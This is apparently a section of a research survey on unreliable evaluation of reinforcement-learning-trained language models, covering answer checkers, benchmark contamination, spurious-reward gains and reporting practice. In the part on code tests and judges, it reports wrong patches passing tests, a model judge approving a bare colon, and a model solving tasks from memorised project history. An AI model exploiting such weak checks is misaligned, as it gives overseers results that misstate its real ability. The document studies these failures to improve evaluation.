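Even in mathematics, two grading programs can give different verdicts on the same answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such grading errors. One audit tested four configurations of common maths checkers on answers that were mathematically identical to the reference but written differently. The strictest accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. Another study found that the way a program extracts the final answer can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points, more than the gains reported for many methods.

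The AIME largely avoids this problem because every answer is a whole number below 1,000. Questions whose answers are fractions, formulas or names are more likely to be affected. Rule-based checkers recognised 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science.

Tests for code tend to err the other way, by accepting wrong solutions. For 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Model judges also tend to accept wrong answers, and researchers have got some to approve a response consisting only of a colon. Using several judges helps less than it seems, because their mistakes overlap. In one study, nine frontier models provided about as much independent information as two.

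A checker's errors affect training as well as testing. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which rewarding correct answers that the checker had rejected raised the final score from 51.8% to 54.5%. Two papers that use the same algorithm with different checkers may therefore produce different models and also score them differently.

### Questions the model has already seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of a test question and checked whether they completed the rest word for word. A model that has never seen the question should almost never manage this. The table shows the percentage of questions completed exactly:

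| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |

Given only part of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500. Its pretraining data evidently included much of the test. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions soon after they take place, also found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024.

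All five systems in the SimpleTIR comparison start from Qwen2.5 models. Contamination makes their absolute scores hard to interpret, and AIME 2025 is the less contaminated of the two exams. Contamination doesn't easily explain SimpleTIR's lead, since SimpleTIR's plain base model had memorised less than the maths models.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 software repair tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not clearly specify. In its written reasoning, the model correctly dated the parameter to around version 4.1 of the software. That knowledge came from the project's later history rather than from working out the fix.

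### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. The unrelated rewards did not work for Llama or OLMo models.

It seems strange that random rewards could do anything. If the reward is independent of the answer, the positive and negative advantages should cancel on average. The clip in PPO and GRPO prevents this. Suppose a token's advantage is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and its importance ratio has drifted to $\rho$ because of updates on other tokens. Writing $\rho_c$ for the clipped ratio, the average objective is

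$$\tfrac{1}{2}\min(\rho,\rho_c) - \tfrac{1}{2}\max(\rho,\rho_c) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,|\rho-\rho_c|.$$

This is zero inside the clipping range and negative outside it, so training pulls the ratio back whenever it leaves the range. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach a ratio of 1.2, so it can only be pushed up, while a token with a probability of 0.01 can easily exceed 1.2 and then gets pushed down. As a result, behaviours that were already common tend to become more common.

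The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to this bias. The habit is reasoning in code that the model writes but doesn't run. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that training with spurious rewards raised the share of such responses from about 65% to over 90%, and that these responses were more often right.

Wu and colleagues instead blame contamination. They generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and repeated the training on them. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly made it worse. This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach mathematics. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of memorisation, because long calculations also require different skills from competition problems.

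Two later papers complicate both accounts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is. It argues that its training questions don't overlap with Qwen's listed sources, though this doesn't settle whether the model had seen the test questions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) took two checkpoints of the same OLMo-2 model, which differed only in that the second had been trained on five billion more tokens, and trained both on identical responses with identical random rewards. The results still differed, so they must depend on what the model already knows as well as on which answers happened to receive a reward.

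A low starting score can also make the gain look larger than it is. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers with other published scores for the same models. Graphcore Research's summary of *Spurious Rewards* notes that critics put the starting model's accuracy at 64.3% rather than 49.4%. From that baseline, random rewards would add 6.5 points instead of 21.4, and correct rewards would add 14.2 instead of 29.1. Chandak and colleagues concede that some of the higher baselines include worked examples in the prompt, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowered the base models' scores, and that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the template. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a meaningless prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points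 over the default prompt without any training.

These results weaken comparisons between reward designs on maths tests with Qwen2.5. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a Qwen2.5 model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 even when the rewards were inverted for 40% of the questions, against 75.9% with correct rewards. If such a drastic change lowers the score by only about four points, the test can hardly distinguish two sensible rewards. ToRL also reports a growing share of responses with code, but this is weak evidence of learning from the reward, because random rewards can produce a similar rise. None of this shows that tool-use training is ineffective. A model can't retrieve the contents of a simulated shop's database from memory, so gains of 40 points there need another explanation.

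### What papers disclose

Zhang checked what 42 papers on credit assignment report about their experiments. Of these, 15 concern reasoning in a single response and 27 concern agents.

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A matched baseline that scores whole attempts | 40 |
| An ablation of the credit method | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for both methods | 19 (another 21 in part) |
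| A figure for the extra cost of the method | 21 (another 2 give a proxy) |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| Results from repeated evaluation of one trained model | 7 |
| No estimate of uncertainty | 21 |

The remaining four papers that reported uncertainty used a bootstrap, a significance test or an unclear method. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training, compared with nine of the 27 on agents, even though agents usually take longer to train.

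Almost every paper has a baseline, but fewer than half fully match its conditions to those of the method. Only a quarter repeat the training, so most can't show that their gain would hold with a new seed. The 42 papers are not a random sample, so the proportions may differ in the wider field. A method may also work even if its paper leaves out some of these details.

Zhang removed a table of reported gains from an earlier version of the survey because the experiments differed too much to rank. According to Zhang, a valid comparison would change only the method and keep the same starting model, data, optimiser, attempt budget, task version and answer checker.

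### Proposals for fairer comparison

Zhang's checklist requires authors to name the exact base model, training data and test split, train a baseline from the same model, and report the total computing time and the average length of an attempt. It only recommends reporting variation over at least three seeds, but this should arguably be compulsory too, given how much the results above depend on chance.

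Using the same settings for every method can still favour one of them. PPO's critic needs its own learning rate, for example, so settings tuned for GRPO may make PPO look worse than it is. Giving each method the same amount of tuning is fairer, and researchers could report how many configurations they tried for each.

Wu and colleagues recommend using uncontaminated tests and more than one model family. For tool use, a training run with random rewards would be an easy additional control, because any gain that still appears can't come from the reward. A baseline with a carefully chosen prompt and the same tools would show which gains are possible without training.

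Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish both a second score on any cleaner subset of the test and an audit trail, including known faults, hidden requirements and checks for leaked questions. For SWE-bench Verified, a score without the faulty problems would have shown how much room for improvement was left.

OpenAI calls for private tests written by experts, which are less likely to leak but more expensive to build. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code licensed from real companies, which largely avoids contamination, but it has only ten tasks. The leading system, Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. With so few tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks can reach 15 points, so the scores are imprecise.

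Controlled experiments are usually a better guide to a method than leaderboards, because a difference in results within one experiment has fewer possible explanations than a difference between two papers. The TravelPlanner study mostly changed one factor at a time, and Chen and Yuille trained the same models with Agentic-DPO and GRPO, averaging results over three runs. However, such experiments cover few tasks and small models.
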